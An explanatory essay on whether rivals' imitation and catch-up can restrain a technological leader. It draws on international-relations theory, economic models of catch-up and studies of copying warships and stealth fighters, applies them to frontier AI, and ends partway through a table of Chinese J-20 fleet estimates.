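# Imitation and catch-up as a check on a technological leader, from warships to frontier AI

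## What catching up means and why it might restrain a leader

Technological catch-up happens when a state or firm that is behind in a technology reaches the leader's level, usually by copying part of what the leader has done. Economists have studied it in textiles, steel and cars, and scholars of war have studied it in battleships, nuclear weapons and jet fighters. If one state gains a lead in artificial intelligence large enough to matter in war or the world economy, will others catch up by copying before it can use that lead?

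In this argument, the leader is the state or firm with the most capable version of a technology, and a follower is one trying to reach that level. In AI both are usually companies, though the worry about unchecked power is mostly about the states behind them. If followers catch up quickly, no leader stays dangerously far ahead for long, and being first is worth less than it seems. Otherwise, a head start of a year or two could let the leader settle things in ways that are hard to undo.

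### Why theorists expect rivals to copy the leader

The expectation comes from neorealism, a school of international relations theory. Neorealists hold that states have no government above them to protect them, so each must provide for its own security and watch the power of the others. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded the school, compared states to firms in a market. A firm that finds a cheaper way to build cars forces its competitors to adopt the method or lose business. Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states likewise copy the military innovations of the most capable country, and the main contenders' weapons end up looking much alike. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin 2025) describes the mechanism as a loop in which one state finds a better way of generating power, its rival adopts the method before the gap can grow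 and then looks for an improvement of its own, and the first state copies that in turn.

Neorealists call this internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength to match a rival's, as opposed to external balancing, in which it finds allies. Parent and Rosato (2015) found in *Balancing in Neorealism* that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided alliances but consistently armed themselves and imitated their rivals' military advances. If that is right, imitation is the main check on a leader, and where copying is slow or impossible, a threatened state can't safely assume that a coalition will restrain the leader instead.

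Gilpin (1981) reaches much the same conclusion from a longer historical view. *War and Change in World Politics* argues that every dominant state owes its position to some advantage over its neighbours, and that the techniques behind that advantage spread. The dominant state helps to create its own challengers, by example and often by direct teaching. Roman military skills passed to the German tribes, and Mongol horsemen acquired Chinese metallurgy and used it to conquer China. As the leader's superiority shrinks, the cost of staying dominant rises. Gilpin concludes that states can use secrecy to slow the spread of techniques but cannot prevent it. His examples include Greek fire (the Byzantine navy's incendiary weapon), the spinning jenny, nuclear energy and computers.

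This is a generalisation from history, and Gilpin acknowledges that nobody had tested it. It is also hard to apply to AI, because it concerns the long term and the historical cases mostly play out over generations. A ten-year delay in the Germans learning Roman tactics hardly matters to the fall of Rome, but a delay that long might be all a leader needs when the technology changes noticeably within months. For AI, it would therefore be most useful to measure the slowing that Gilpin concedes in passing.

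### Lag and gap

"How far behind is the follower?" can mean two different things. The lag is the time since the leader first reached the level the follower has now. The gap is the difference in capability between them on the same date. With invented numbers:

- The leader's best model scores 140 on 1 January and 150 on 1 July; the follower's best model first reaches 140 on 1 July.
- On 1 July the lag is six months and the gap is 10 points.

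If the leader had improved twice as fast and scored 160 on 1 July, the lag would still be six months but the gap would be 20 points. When progress is steady, the gap is the lag multiplied by the leader's rate of improvement. So a follower can shorten its lag and still fall further behind in capability. If the lag fell to four months while the leader sped up to four points a month, the gap would grow from the original 10 points to 16.

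The research group Epoch AI publishes both measures, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. It estimates that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. A single release can quickly change the gap in points. When the Chinese firm Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the model scored about six points below GPT-5.4 Pro, from the American developer OpenAI. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the difference grew to nearly eight points, although Moonshot had fallen only three days further behind. A difference of a point or two is weak evidence, however, because the margin of error for Kimi K2.6's score alone runs from about 148 to 159.

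Both the lag and the gap matter in judging whether catch-up might restrain a leader. The lag is how long the leader has something the follower lacks. The gap indicates only roughly how much the leader could do with it in that time, since eight points might make no practical difference in one field and be decisive in another.

### What there is to copy

A follower may copy a finished product, the knowledge of how to make it, or the capacity to make it in quantity. An air force that buys or captures a jet fighter, for example, has one aircraft, which it can fly until it runs out of spare parts. It might build another if it also has the drawings and engineers who understand them. To put several hundred in the air, it needs alloys, machine tools, trained workers, test ranges and a great deal of money. Even the drawings leave out tacit knowledge, which experienced people and teams have but no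 document captures.

The balance among these has changed over time. Gilpin writes that premodern societies seldom needed a sophisticated economy to adopt a new weapon or tactic. In the modern world, an advanced economic and scientific base has become a much more important condition. This considerably qualifies the Mongol example, because seeing or even obtaining the leader's technology used to help a follower more than it does now.

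### How developers make and run a frontier model

AI divides up differently from fighters because of how a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, is made. Such a model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The network is useless until it is trained. During training, an algorithm repeatedly shows it examples, checks its output and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, until the weights hold whatever the model has learned.

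The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work of building an AI model into stages. Developers first collect huge amounts of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, then filter it and remove duplicates. In pre-training they run the network through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which they refine in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an automatic process rewards good results, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. Post-training takes less computing but more skilled labour than pre-training. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as tools for searching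 the web or operating a computer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Using the finished model also takes computing. Each time someone asks it a question, chips must run the input through the weights, a step called inference. Much of the recent improvement has come from models that reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing per question. "Compute" means the chips and computing time used to train, test and run models.

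The finished product is a file of numbers, the model's weights. A copied fighter is an imitation, and usually a worse one, but a copy of the weights is the leader's model itself, works exactly as well, and costs almost nothing to make. The weights are useless without chips to run them on, though, and a state with few chips will get far less work out of the same model than a state with many. The file also doesn't record how its makers chose the data or ran the training, so it gives only partial help with the next model. Copying it brings the follower up to the leader's level on that day, while the leader's researchers keep working on better models.

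Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, run and modify. These are called open-weight models. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so customers see only the answers. Information about methods is harder to get. Some developers describe their work in detail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how companies build most of the advanced models.

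A follower has several routes to the leader's level, and in practice it will mix them:

- It can do the research again for itself, with the advantage of knowing that the thing is possible.
- Published papers and open-weight models offer methods and starting points for free.
- Researchers who leave the leader take their know-how with them, including the tacit part.
- Through distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which needs no access to the stronger model's weights but cannot by itself carry anyone past the frontier.
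- Spies and hackers can steal the weights, or the research secrets behind them.
- And a follower can buy, smuggle or manufacture chips, since every other route sooner or later runs into a need for compute.

### Two steps, either of which can fail

The argument that imitation restrains a leader assumes both that followers catch up fast and that catching up restrains the leader. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people who find the argument comforting tend to conflate the two.

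A state may be slow to catch up even when it has strong reasons to do so. Gilpin thought societies differ greatly in their capacity to learn from others, "for reasons beyond our present understanding", and noted that the medieval Muslim empires never took up artillery to any great extent. Rulers in late imperial China, premodern Japan and early modern Europe at times deliberately kept advanced weapons out because they feared what the lower classes might do with them.

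Haym and Motin compare China and Japan, which responded differently to about the same pressure. By 1860, after an American squadron had forced itself on Japan and Britain and France had fought their way into China, both countries should have seen that they now had to compete with European powers. China looked better placed, with a large, rich population and centuries of efficient bureaucracy, while Japan's central government had limited control over its own territory until 1868. Yet Japan reformed within a few decades and defeated Russia in 1905. China's leaders took until about 1900 to accept how far the balance of power had shifted, and reform failed even then. Haym and Motin argue that long dominance embeds old practices, because leaders and elites who have been on top for centuries don't believe they need to copy anybody. If so, a state that remembers being weak should imitate quickly.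 The idea is plausible, but it rests on two countries, and they identify embeddedness partly by the resistance to reform that it is meant to explain. Even without the theory, the Chinese case is good enough evidence that a capable state can remain unreformed for forty years under strong pressure.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) raises a more general challenge, arguing that advanced weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money.

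A follower can catch up without restraining the leader. Waltz gave reasons to expect restraint in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He argued that a world with a single dominant power is the least durable arrangement, partly because such powers take on too much, and partly because weaker states fear what a dominant power might do next, however moderately it behaves now. The Soviet Union and the United States had constrained each other, and Waltz thought the Soviet collapse left American policy free to become capricious. So parity, or something near it, seems to produce restraint, at least between two nuclear-armed states over forty years. It is less clear whether a follower that is close but still behind restrains the leader at all, and most AI followers are in that position.

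Waltz also allowed that balancing is not inevitable. European states kept accepting American leadership through NATO after the Soviet threat ended, partly, in Waltz's view, because a distant dominant power was better than a nearby one. Followers may choose to live with a leader rather than try to restrain it.

Neorealist theory predicts that a disrupted balance of power will one day return, but Waltz writes that it "cannot say when". He cites another scholar, William Wohlforth, who agreed that the balance would return after the Cold War but expected it to take a long time. Such a theory can be correct and still be little help to a state facing a leader with a decisive AI system and a year to use it. That state needs to know how many months a follower would take to catch up and what the leader could do in the meantime.

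## Why following can be cheaper than leading

A leader pays for its failures as well as its successes. It tries methods that don't work, builds equipment that turns out to be the wrong size, and trains people in skills that nobody has taught before. A follower can see which method worked and start there. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness. A latecomer advances faster and more cheaply because it can borrow what the leader had to invent. This is the main economic reason to expect catch-up. In the standard model, however, a follower that only borrows gets close to the leader and then stays behind indefinitely.

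### Veblen and Gerschenkron on German industry

The idea comes from attempts to explain how Germany caught up with Britain in the nineteenth century. In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that technology had become easier to transfer. Craft knowledge had spread only when skilled workers migrated, but Veblen thought the new machine technology could be "held and transmitted in definite and unequivocal shape". *Innovation and catching-up* (Fagerberg and Godinho, 2003) describes this in modern terms as a shift from tacit knowledge to knowledge that people could write down. German firms could take over British technology ready-made without sharing the cost of developing it, so catching up depended mostly on whether it was profitable. Veblen expected France, Italy, Russia and Japan to follow soon.

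Veblen also thought that leading carried a penalty. Britain's railway tracks, sidings and loading equipment had been built for small goods wagons. Bigger wagons would have been more efficient, but nobody could introduce them without rebuilding much of the rest. Germany industrialised later and had less to scrap. This advantage is separate from the saving on research, and it probably matters less where equipment goes out of date within a few years, as AI chips do.

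Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, thought catching up was much harder than Veblen had supposed. He first set out his view in an essay for a 1951 conference, published in 1952, which became the opening chapter of *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962). He agreed that a large stock of borrowable technology gave a backward country the chance to grow quickly. For example, German ironmasters built the newest type of blast furnace and soon had better ones than the English, and by the early 1900s the furnaces of southern Russia were overtaking the German ones. But he mainly wanted to show that backward countries industrialise differently, as well as faster, against Marx's claim that they would come to resemble the advanced country.

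The difference came from the scale of industrial plants, which were small when Britain industrialised and needed few supporting institutions. By the time Germany industrialised, plants were so large and complex that it needed new ways of raising money and organising industry. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, describes the argument as one about substitutes for missing prerequisites. In Germany, large banks supplied the capital that Britain had accumulated gradually. Russia was more backward still, so the state had to supply the capital, and did so more coercively, by holding down consumption to free resources for industry. The further behind a country started, the more it relied on large plants, heavy industry and borrowed technology, and the less its farmers could provide a market for factory goods.

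Veblen and Gerschenkron disagreed about whether the profit motive is enough for a country to catch up. Fagerberg and Godinho think the later Asian cases mostly support Gerschenkron. After 1868 the Japanese government rebuilt the legal and educational systems. It also started businesses in industries it considered strategic, and later sold many of those businesses. After 1945 the trade ministry steered credit and protected chosen industries. Economists still argue about how much of Japan's growth the government deserves credit for, and some of its interventions were mistakes. Gerschenkron knew there were exceptions. Denmark, for example, caught up by selling farm products to Britain, without targeting the advanced industries of the day.

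A more serious problem is that Gerschenkron built the theory largely from successes. Fishlow points out that he treated Austria as a failed case but gave failure no central place in the theory. If backwardness provokes countries into creating the institutions they need, it is puzzling that so few have done so. Fagerberg and Godinho quote an estimate that income per head in the richest country was about five times that in the poorest 250 years ago, and is about 400 times now.

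Both accounts seem to apply partly to frontier AI. Papers and model weights spread at least as easily as Veblen imagined, but training a new model takes the kind of large capital investment that Gerschenkron described.

### A model of the follower's lag

Neither Veblen nor Gerschenkron said how close a follower should get to the leader. The standard answer comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They wanted to explain why education pays, and began with American farmers. Better-educated farmers adopted productive innovations earlier, apparently because they could read the technical literature and tell promising ideas from bad ones. A farmer who couldn't do that was sensible to wait until the neighbours had made money from a new seed.

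In Nelson and Phelps's first model, the follower trails by a fixed lag, which is shorter when people are more educated. They found this unsatisfactory because people should adopt faster when there is more to gain, and because an extra year of schooling can't shorten the lag immediately. In their second model, the follower's speed depends on how far behind it is.

Call the frontier level of technology T and the follower's level A. Nelson and Phelps assumed that the frontier grows at a constant rate g, so dT/dt = gT. The follower closes a share φ of the remaining gap per year, so dA/dt = φ(T − A). The lag follows in four steps:

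1. Divide the follower's equation by A. Its growth rate is φ(T/A − 1), which is higher the further behind it is. This is the advantage of backwardness.
2. The ratio T/A stops changing when the follower and the frontier grow at the same rate, that is, when φ(T/A − 1) = g.
3. Rearranging gives T/A = 1 + g/φ.
4. To turn the ratio into a lag, ask how many years ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The frontier's level w years ago was T × e^(−gw). Setting this equal to A gives w = ln(T/A)/g, so the lag is ln(1 + g/φ)/g.

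A follower grows faster than the frontier if it is further back than this, and more slowly if it is closer, so it ends up at the same ratio to the frontier wherever it starts.

Suppose that the frontier grows at a rate g of 0.5 a year and the follower closes the gap at a rate φ of 2 a year. φ can exceed 1 because the closing is continuous. At a φ of 2, the follower would close about 15% of the gap in a month if the frontier stood still. The ratio of the frontier to the follower settles at 1 + 0.5/2 = 1.25, so the frontier is 25% ahead. The lag is ln(1.25)/0.5 = 0.446 years, or about 5.4 months. If the follower learned twice as fast, with a φ of 4, the lag would be about 2.8 months. A faster frontier would widen the ratio but slightly shorten the lag.

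In the model, a follower that starts at half the frontier's level never gets closer than 5.4 months behind, but its early progress can misleadingly suggest that it will catch up. It starts 16.6 months behind and at first grows four times as fast as the frontier. A year later it is only about 6.1 months behind. Extrapolating from that year would predict that it draws level in another seven months.

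These percentages only make sense for a measure of technology with meaningful ratios, such as output per worker. The Epoch Capabilities Index may not be such a measure, so a ratio of 1.25 shouldn't be read as a 25% difference in scores.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the follower only imitates. As A approaches T, the follower has less to copy, and if A equaled T, it would stop improving. As long as the frontier keeps moving, T/A stays above 1 however large φ is, so a pure imitator never fully catches up.

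In Nelson and Phelps's model, T is the level that best practice would reach if every new technique spread instantly. It measures knowledge open to anyone able to use it, not the level of a rival country. Treating T as a leader's level assumes that the leader uses everything it knows and hides none of it. A leader that keeps secrets lowers φ, or leaves the follower catching up to a level below the true frontier.

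In the model, the frontier also advances at the same rate whatever the followers do. In practice, copying probably affects the leader. A company that expects rivals to match its product within months has less to gain from inventing it, and might spend less on research or publish less. It might also work faster to stay ahead. The model can't show which response to expect, and Nelson and Phelps called their two models "partial" and "excessively simple".

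The model's final assumption, that the advantage of backwardness has no limit, fits the historical record worst. It implies that a country a hundred years behind learns faster than one ten years behind, as long as φ is the same for both.

### What imitation costs and how long it takes

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) is the best-known measurement of imitation costs. It covers 48 new products from American firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long.

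Imitation is cheaper, but perhaps by less than one would expect, partly because the imitator also has to pay to build plant and start up manufacture. The time saving also helps the follower less than it might seem to. If the innovator took three years and the imitator starts work on the day of the launch, the copy arrives 2.1 years later. The lag is short only if the follower starts before the leader finishes or the product takes little time to develop.

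Individual cases varied widely around the average. In about one case in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating, typically because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked. The firms in the study worked in the same industries as the innovators and already had engineers and laboratories, so the figures are closer to a best case than to what an average country could expect. They also don't carry over to complex weapons, which Gilli and Gilli consider an exception.

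Countries have been much slower than firms. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 major technologies over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The lag behind the leading country was shorter, because the 45 years include a period when even the leader hardly used the technology. But adopting a technology is easier than making it. A country could install telephones long before it could manufacture an exchange.

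Technology adoption has also been closely correlated with income, with poorer countries adopting more slowly. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, compare countries' use of the telegram in 1900, the telephone in 1950 and the internet in 2000. In each case, poorer countries used the technology less, even though it was already well established elsewhere. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show whether low income caused low use or the reverse, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the countries furthest behind borrow fastest.

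### Why many followers stay far behind

The usual explanation is that followers differ in absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, institutions and equipment needed to use borrowed knowledge. The term comes from *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), in which Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. For example, a chemist can learn much more from a rival's patent than an accountant can.

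Research therefore both produces new things and keeps a firm able to understand what others have produced. A firm that cuts its own research because it can copy others may lose the ability to copy after a few years. Cohen and Levinthal thought the effect builds up over time, so a firm that neglects a fast-moving field early on may not notice later opportunities there. Because a borrower has to keep paying for its own research, borrowing is a good deal more expensive than Veblen supposed.

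In the Nelson and Phelps model, absorptive capacity is part of φ, the share of its gap that a follower closes each year. Suppose the frontier grows at 2% a year. A follower that closes 10% of its gap each year settles about nine years behind, and one that closes 1% settles about 55 years behind. Both eventually grow at 2%, but the second stays at a third of the frontier's level. A slow learner still benefits from being behind, but it has to be far behind before the benefit is large enough for it to match the leader's growth.

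Acemoglu and colleagues give the current version of this theory, in which firms decide how much to spend on adopting technology. A follower's level relative to the frontier, q, settles at

q = (θβπ / Γ(ρ + g))^(1/ε)

Here θ is absorptive capacity, π is the profit from a newly adopted product, and β is the chance that the firm keeps that profit instead of losing it to corruption or expropriation. Γ is the cost of adoption, ρ is how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and g is again the frontier's growth rate. ε is the strength of the advantage of backwardness, and a higher ε also makes convergence faster.

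With the model's illustrative values, the follower settles at about 55% of the frontier's level, which is a lag of about 40 years because the frontier grows at 1.5% a year. If absorptive capacity were 50% higher, the follower would reach about 80%, a lag of 15 years. These values aren't estimates for any country, but they suggest that moderate differences in schools, management or courts could change the lag by decades. The lag also depends on how fast the technology advances. At the growth rate of 0.5 in the earlier example, a follower at 55% of the frontier would be only about 14 months behind, so a short lag in a fast-moving field is not good evidence that the follower learns well.

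A technology may also suit the leader better than the follower. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss research on seeds, which breeders develop to resist the pests of their own country. Farmers in places with different pests are much less likely to get the new varieties, and this mismatch may account for up to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries.

In the theory so far, every country eventually grows at the frontier's rate. This roughly fits the period since the 1950s, when the world distribution of income has been largely stable, but not the two centuries before it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest adding a threshold below which a country becomes much worse at absorbing frontier technology. Countries above it would behave as in the main model, while those below might settle at a much lower level or fall further behind without limit. Acemoglu and colleagues only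 sketch this extension and don't estimate the threshold. But something like it seems necessary to explain why convergence, where it has happened, has been confined to groups of countries in particular periods.

### When a follower has to start inventing

A follower that has done well by copying eventually runs out of things to copy. Acemoglu and colleagues treat imitation, adaptation and invention as a single activity in their main model, but an extension separates imitation, which draws on the frontier's technology, from innovation, which draws only on what the country already knows. In that extension, imitation yields the most when a country is far from the frontier, and once it is close enough, it does better to put its resources into innovation.

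Countries that overtook a leader also innovated. Fagerberg and Godinho stress that the United States and Germany did more than copy British methods. American firms developed mass production and distribution for a very large market, and German firms organised research in new ways, especially in chemicals and engineering. Japanese carmakers first tried to adopt American mass production, but their home market was too small and varied for long runs of identical cars. They reorganised production so that parts arrived only when needed. Defective parts would then stop the line, so quality had to improve. By 1989 making a car took 16.8 hours in Japan, 25.1 in the United States and 36.2 in Europe, and American firms then borrowed from the Japanese.

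The switch from imitation to invention can fail because the companies and officials who prospered under imitation may have little interest in it. Acemoglu and colleagues give this as one explanation for the middle-income trap, in which a country grows quickly for some decades and then stalls well short of the richest countries. By then, its large established firms are powerful enough to keep out newcomers who might invent something.

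## Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argue that the cost advantage imitators have with ordinary products has largely disappeared for the most advanced weapons. If they are right, imitation, which Waltz and Gilpin expected to restrain a leader, is a much weaker check now than it was before 1914.

If copying were easy, states would have little reason to pay for innovation, because each could wait for somebody else to do it. Gilli and Gilli also point out that Google and Microsoft struggled to match Apple's phones and tablets, although the commercial world is where theorists expect copying to be easiest. In their account, imitation saves time and money only if two conditions hold:

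- Entry barriers are low, so a follower can turn a foreign design into a working weapon without first having to build a new industry.
- The leader's know-how spreads easily, and reaches the follower before the weapon is obsolete.

Gilli and Gilli think industrial countries enjoyed both conditions in the decades around 1900 and have gradually lost them as weapons became more complex. Japan is one of their examples. In 1905 most of its navy's warships were British-made. The navy bought foreign ships, tested them exhaustively and improved on them. By 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. By the 1980s Japan was a world leader in high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16C was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

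### Complexity and small flaws

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The main difficulty is that parts can interfere with one another. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 possible pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs don't interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and fixing one problem can easily cause another. Engineers call the work of making all the parts work together systems integration.

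Software has grown faster than hardware. The F-4 Phantom II had 1,000 lines of code in 1958, the F-22 had 1.7 million in 2006, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015, a doubling roughly every five years. Line counts are a crude measure of difficulty, but the growth makes copying harder because a follower can learn less from taking apart software than hardware. An engineer with a captured aircraft can measure the wing and work out from physics why it has that shape, but can't use physics to work out why a line of code is there.

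The F-117, an American stealth aircraft, shows how the parts of a design can depend on each other. Its designers chose a shape that would hide it from radar, but the shape was so bad aerodynamically that Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most celebrated aircraft designer, believed it would never fly. It flew only because software constantly adjusted the controls, and without that software it couldn't even taxi straight. The software drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of people on computer-assisted flight. Anyone who copied the shape would also have needed comparable software to make the aircraft fly.

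The same dependence explains why one small flaw can ground an aircraft. Software in a modern fighter controls everything from the radar to the pilot's oxygen, and a good radar is of little use if the oxygen supply is unreliable. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the space around a rotating part can disrupt the whole system. Three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above a stealth aircraft's surface are enough to compromise its low visibility to radar. A follower therefore can't get 95% of the performance by getting 95% of the details right.

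### Why money and drawings are not enough

A century ago, a follower could meet most of the demands of weapons production with industries it already had. Car makers moved into aircraft and tanks during the First World War using their existing factories and skills, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Gilli and Gilli argue that the absorptive capacity needed for weapons has since become larger and more specialised. The SR-71, a reconnaissance aircraft, flew at three times the speed of sound, and friction heated its body above 600°F (about 315°C). Lockheed had to develop special fuels, structural materials, sealants, wiring and even paint for it. The machine tools that make military jet engines are more precise than any commercial firm needs. The most demanding skills in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years' experience.

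Even a rich country with excellent civilian industry may have to build a weapons industry before it can copy a weapon. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

Even a country with the right factories would lack the leader's tacit knowledge. Designing a weapon involves a vast number of choices between materials, components and manufacturing methods, and engineers make many of them by judgement after other attempts have failed. The drawings record the choices but usually not the reasons for them. The knowledge is also spread across more people than it used to be. A team of fifty engineers designed the F-117, whereas more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. An engineer who defects from a programme of that size can take only a small part of its knowledge.

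Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known argument of this kind in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which they interviewed designers at the American nuclear laboratories. The basic physics of a bomb was public, and the laboratories had computer programs that simulated explosions. But the programs only approximated reality, so designers had to judge which results to trust and whether a small departure from a tested design would matter. New designers learned this judgment by working alongside experienced ones and seeing how their predictions held up in nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped for a generation, the skill could die out, and a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

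They also noted that most later nuclear programmes took longer than the original American one, which would be odd if the hard part were knowledge that people could write down. Britain took more than five years to build a bomb after deciding to do so, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. This suggests that tacit knowledge mattered, but it can't explain the whole difference, because the later programmes also had less money and industry behind them than the wartime American project.

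The United States lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi had described. When the government needed more of it to refurbish old warheads, it found that few records of the 1980s process survived and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli report that relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million. It took this long even though the Americans had made the material before, owned the remaining records and had no rival trying to stop them. They did eventually succeed, so the lack of tacit knowledge delayed production but did not prevent it permanently.

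### Germany's Dreadnoughts and China's stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli test the theory on two rising powers. They chose imperial Germany's imitation of the British battleship Dreadnought because Germany faced serious obstacles, and China's imitation of the American F-22 because China had almost every advantage. China was slower to catch up despite its advantages in money, open trade and access to foreign secrets. This is hard to explain unless copying became more difficult between the two cases.

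The Royal Navy commissioned Dreadnought in 1906. It had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and was faster and better armoured, so it made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and it also had to pay for a large army. Its naval chief, Admiral Tirpitz, opposed more capable battleships because their cost might break up the political coalition that supported his fleet, and he obstructed German research on turbines. The German navy had known about the all-big-gun design since 1903, but German yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905.

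Germany nonetheless matched Dreadnought in three to five years. By 1910–11, German companies without a foreign partner were building modern turbines, some better than the British ones. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as effective as eight inches from a British firm. Germany had also neglected fire control, the equipment for aiming guns at long range, but it caught up, partly by testing its own device against a British rangefinder it had bought. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hit their targets, which suggests the two fleets' technology was about equal.

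The F-22 entered service in 2005. It combines stealth with engines that can sustain supersonic flight without afterburners and computers that merge its sensor data into one picture. China had started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, when its industry had only built Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. But its military spending rose about tenfold between 1991 and 2017, and most of the world's big jet-engine makers set up operations in the country. Russia licensed China to build the Su-27 fighter and trained its workers. Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and China also acquired an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia.

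China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the F-22. Its sides and rear were easier to detect, and its engines could not supercruise. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but the one intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later engineers reportedly still hadn't found the main cause of its problems. The Chinese engines in a copy of the older Su-27 at one point needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian original. The J-20 and the F-22 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to entry into service, so imitation seems to have saved China almost no time.

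Gilli and Gilli are less convincing on cost. They put China's saving at 14 to 20%, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30%. They also compare only prices per aircraft, not spending on research and development, where a follower expects to make most of its savings.

### How far the two cases can carry the argument

Germany and China began with very different industrial bases. Germany in 1906 was new to advanced battleships, but Krupp was already making superior steel and guns, and German chemical firms could supply better propellants. China in the late 1990s had nothing comparable in aviation. Perhaps Germany caught up quickly because it already had most of the necessary skills, and would have done so in any period. Gilli and Gilli could reply that skills in steel and chemicals transferred to warships because warships were simpler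 then. Two cases can't settle the question, but Japan's disappointing F-2 is probably better evidence for their view than China's J-20, because Japan already had advanced industry in the 1980s.

They also compare a case in which the copyist has all the leader's knowledge. The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and in 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. Much of that would presumably go on tooling and suppliers, so the figure is a poor measure of forgotten know-how. But a foreign copyist would have to pay for the know-how as well as the tooling and suppliers.

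In 2019, little was public about the J-20's radar or data fusion, so Gilli and Gilli inferred weakness there from reports of trouble with its flight-control software. They also treat its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, as a sign of poor design because they make the aircraft more visible to radar from the front. That might be right, but the Chinese air force may also have wanted an aircraft with different strengths from the F-22. If so, some of the differences were deliberate and shouldn't count as failures to copy.

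Gilli and Gilli argue that political will is not enough to match the leader's weapons, although some scholars think any large state that wants to will do so in the long run. The Soviet Union had the will but could not keep up with American weapons from the late 1970s. In their two main cases, Germany's naval leadership was half-hearted about better battleships but caught up within five years, while China's government was committed and well funded and took far longer. A determined government can raise capital, which was the main obstacle in 1906, but it cannot gain twenty years of engine-building experience in five, however much it spends.

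The disagreement is smaller than it looks, though, because political will can sustain spending long enough to build up the experience. Gilli and Gilli say that China can't catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and in a fraction of the time, not that it is destined to fail. Someone who believes in political will could accept their claim.

Scholars also dispute whether commercial technology makes weapons easier to copy. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that growing overlap with the commercial sector could make military technology "lootable". Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*, took up the disagreement with Gilli and Gilli in the journal that had published the original article. Overlap should help a follower most with weapons that use many commercial parts, such as small drones, and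 least with stealth coatings and fighter engines, for which civilian industry has little use.

### Chinese fighters since 2019

Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that China would not easily erode American superiority "any time soon". Their article left open how many aircraft China could build once it had a design it was willing to accept, and this is where the change has been greatest. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, collected successive outside estimates of the fleet:

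| Date | Estimated J-20s | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | about 50 | aircraft built, probably including pre-production ones |
| Late 2022 | at least 200 | deliveries, judging by construction numbers |
| Early 2023 | at least 150 | the front-line fleet |
| Mid-2024 | about 195 | aircraft in service, partly from satellite images |
| Mid-2025 | about 300 | aircraft in service |
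| Mid-2026 | about 500 | deliveries |

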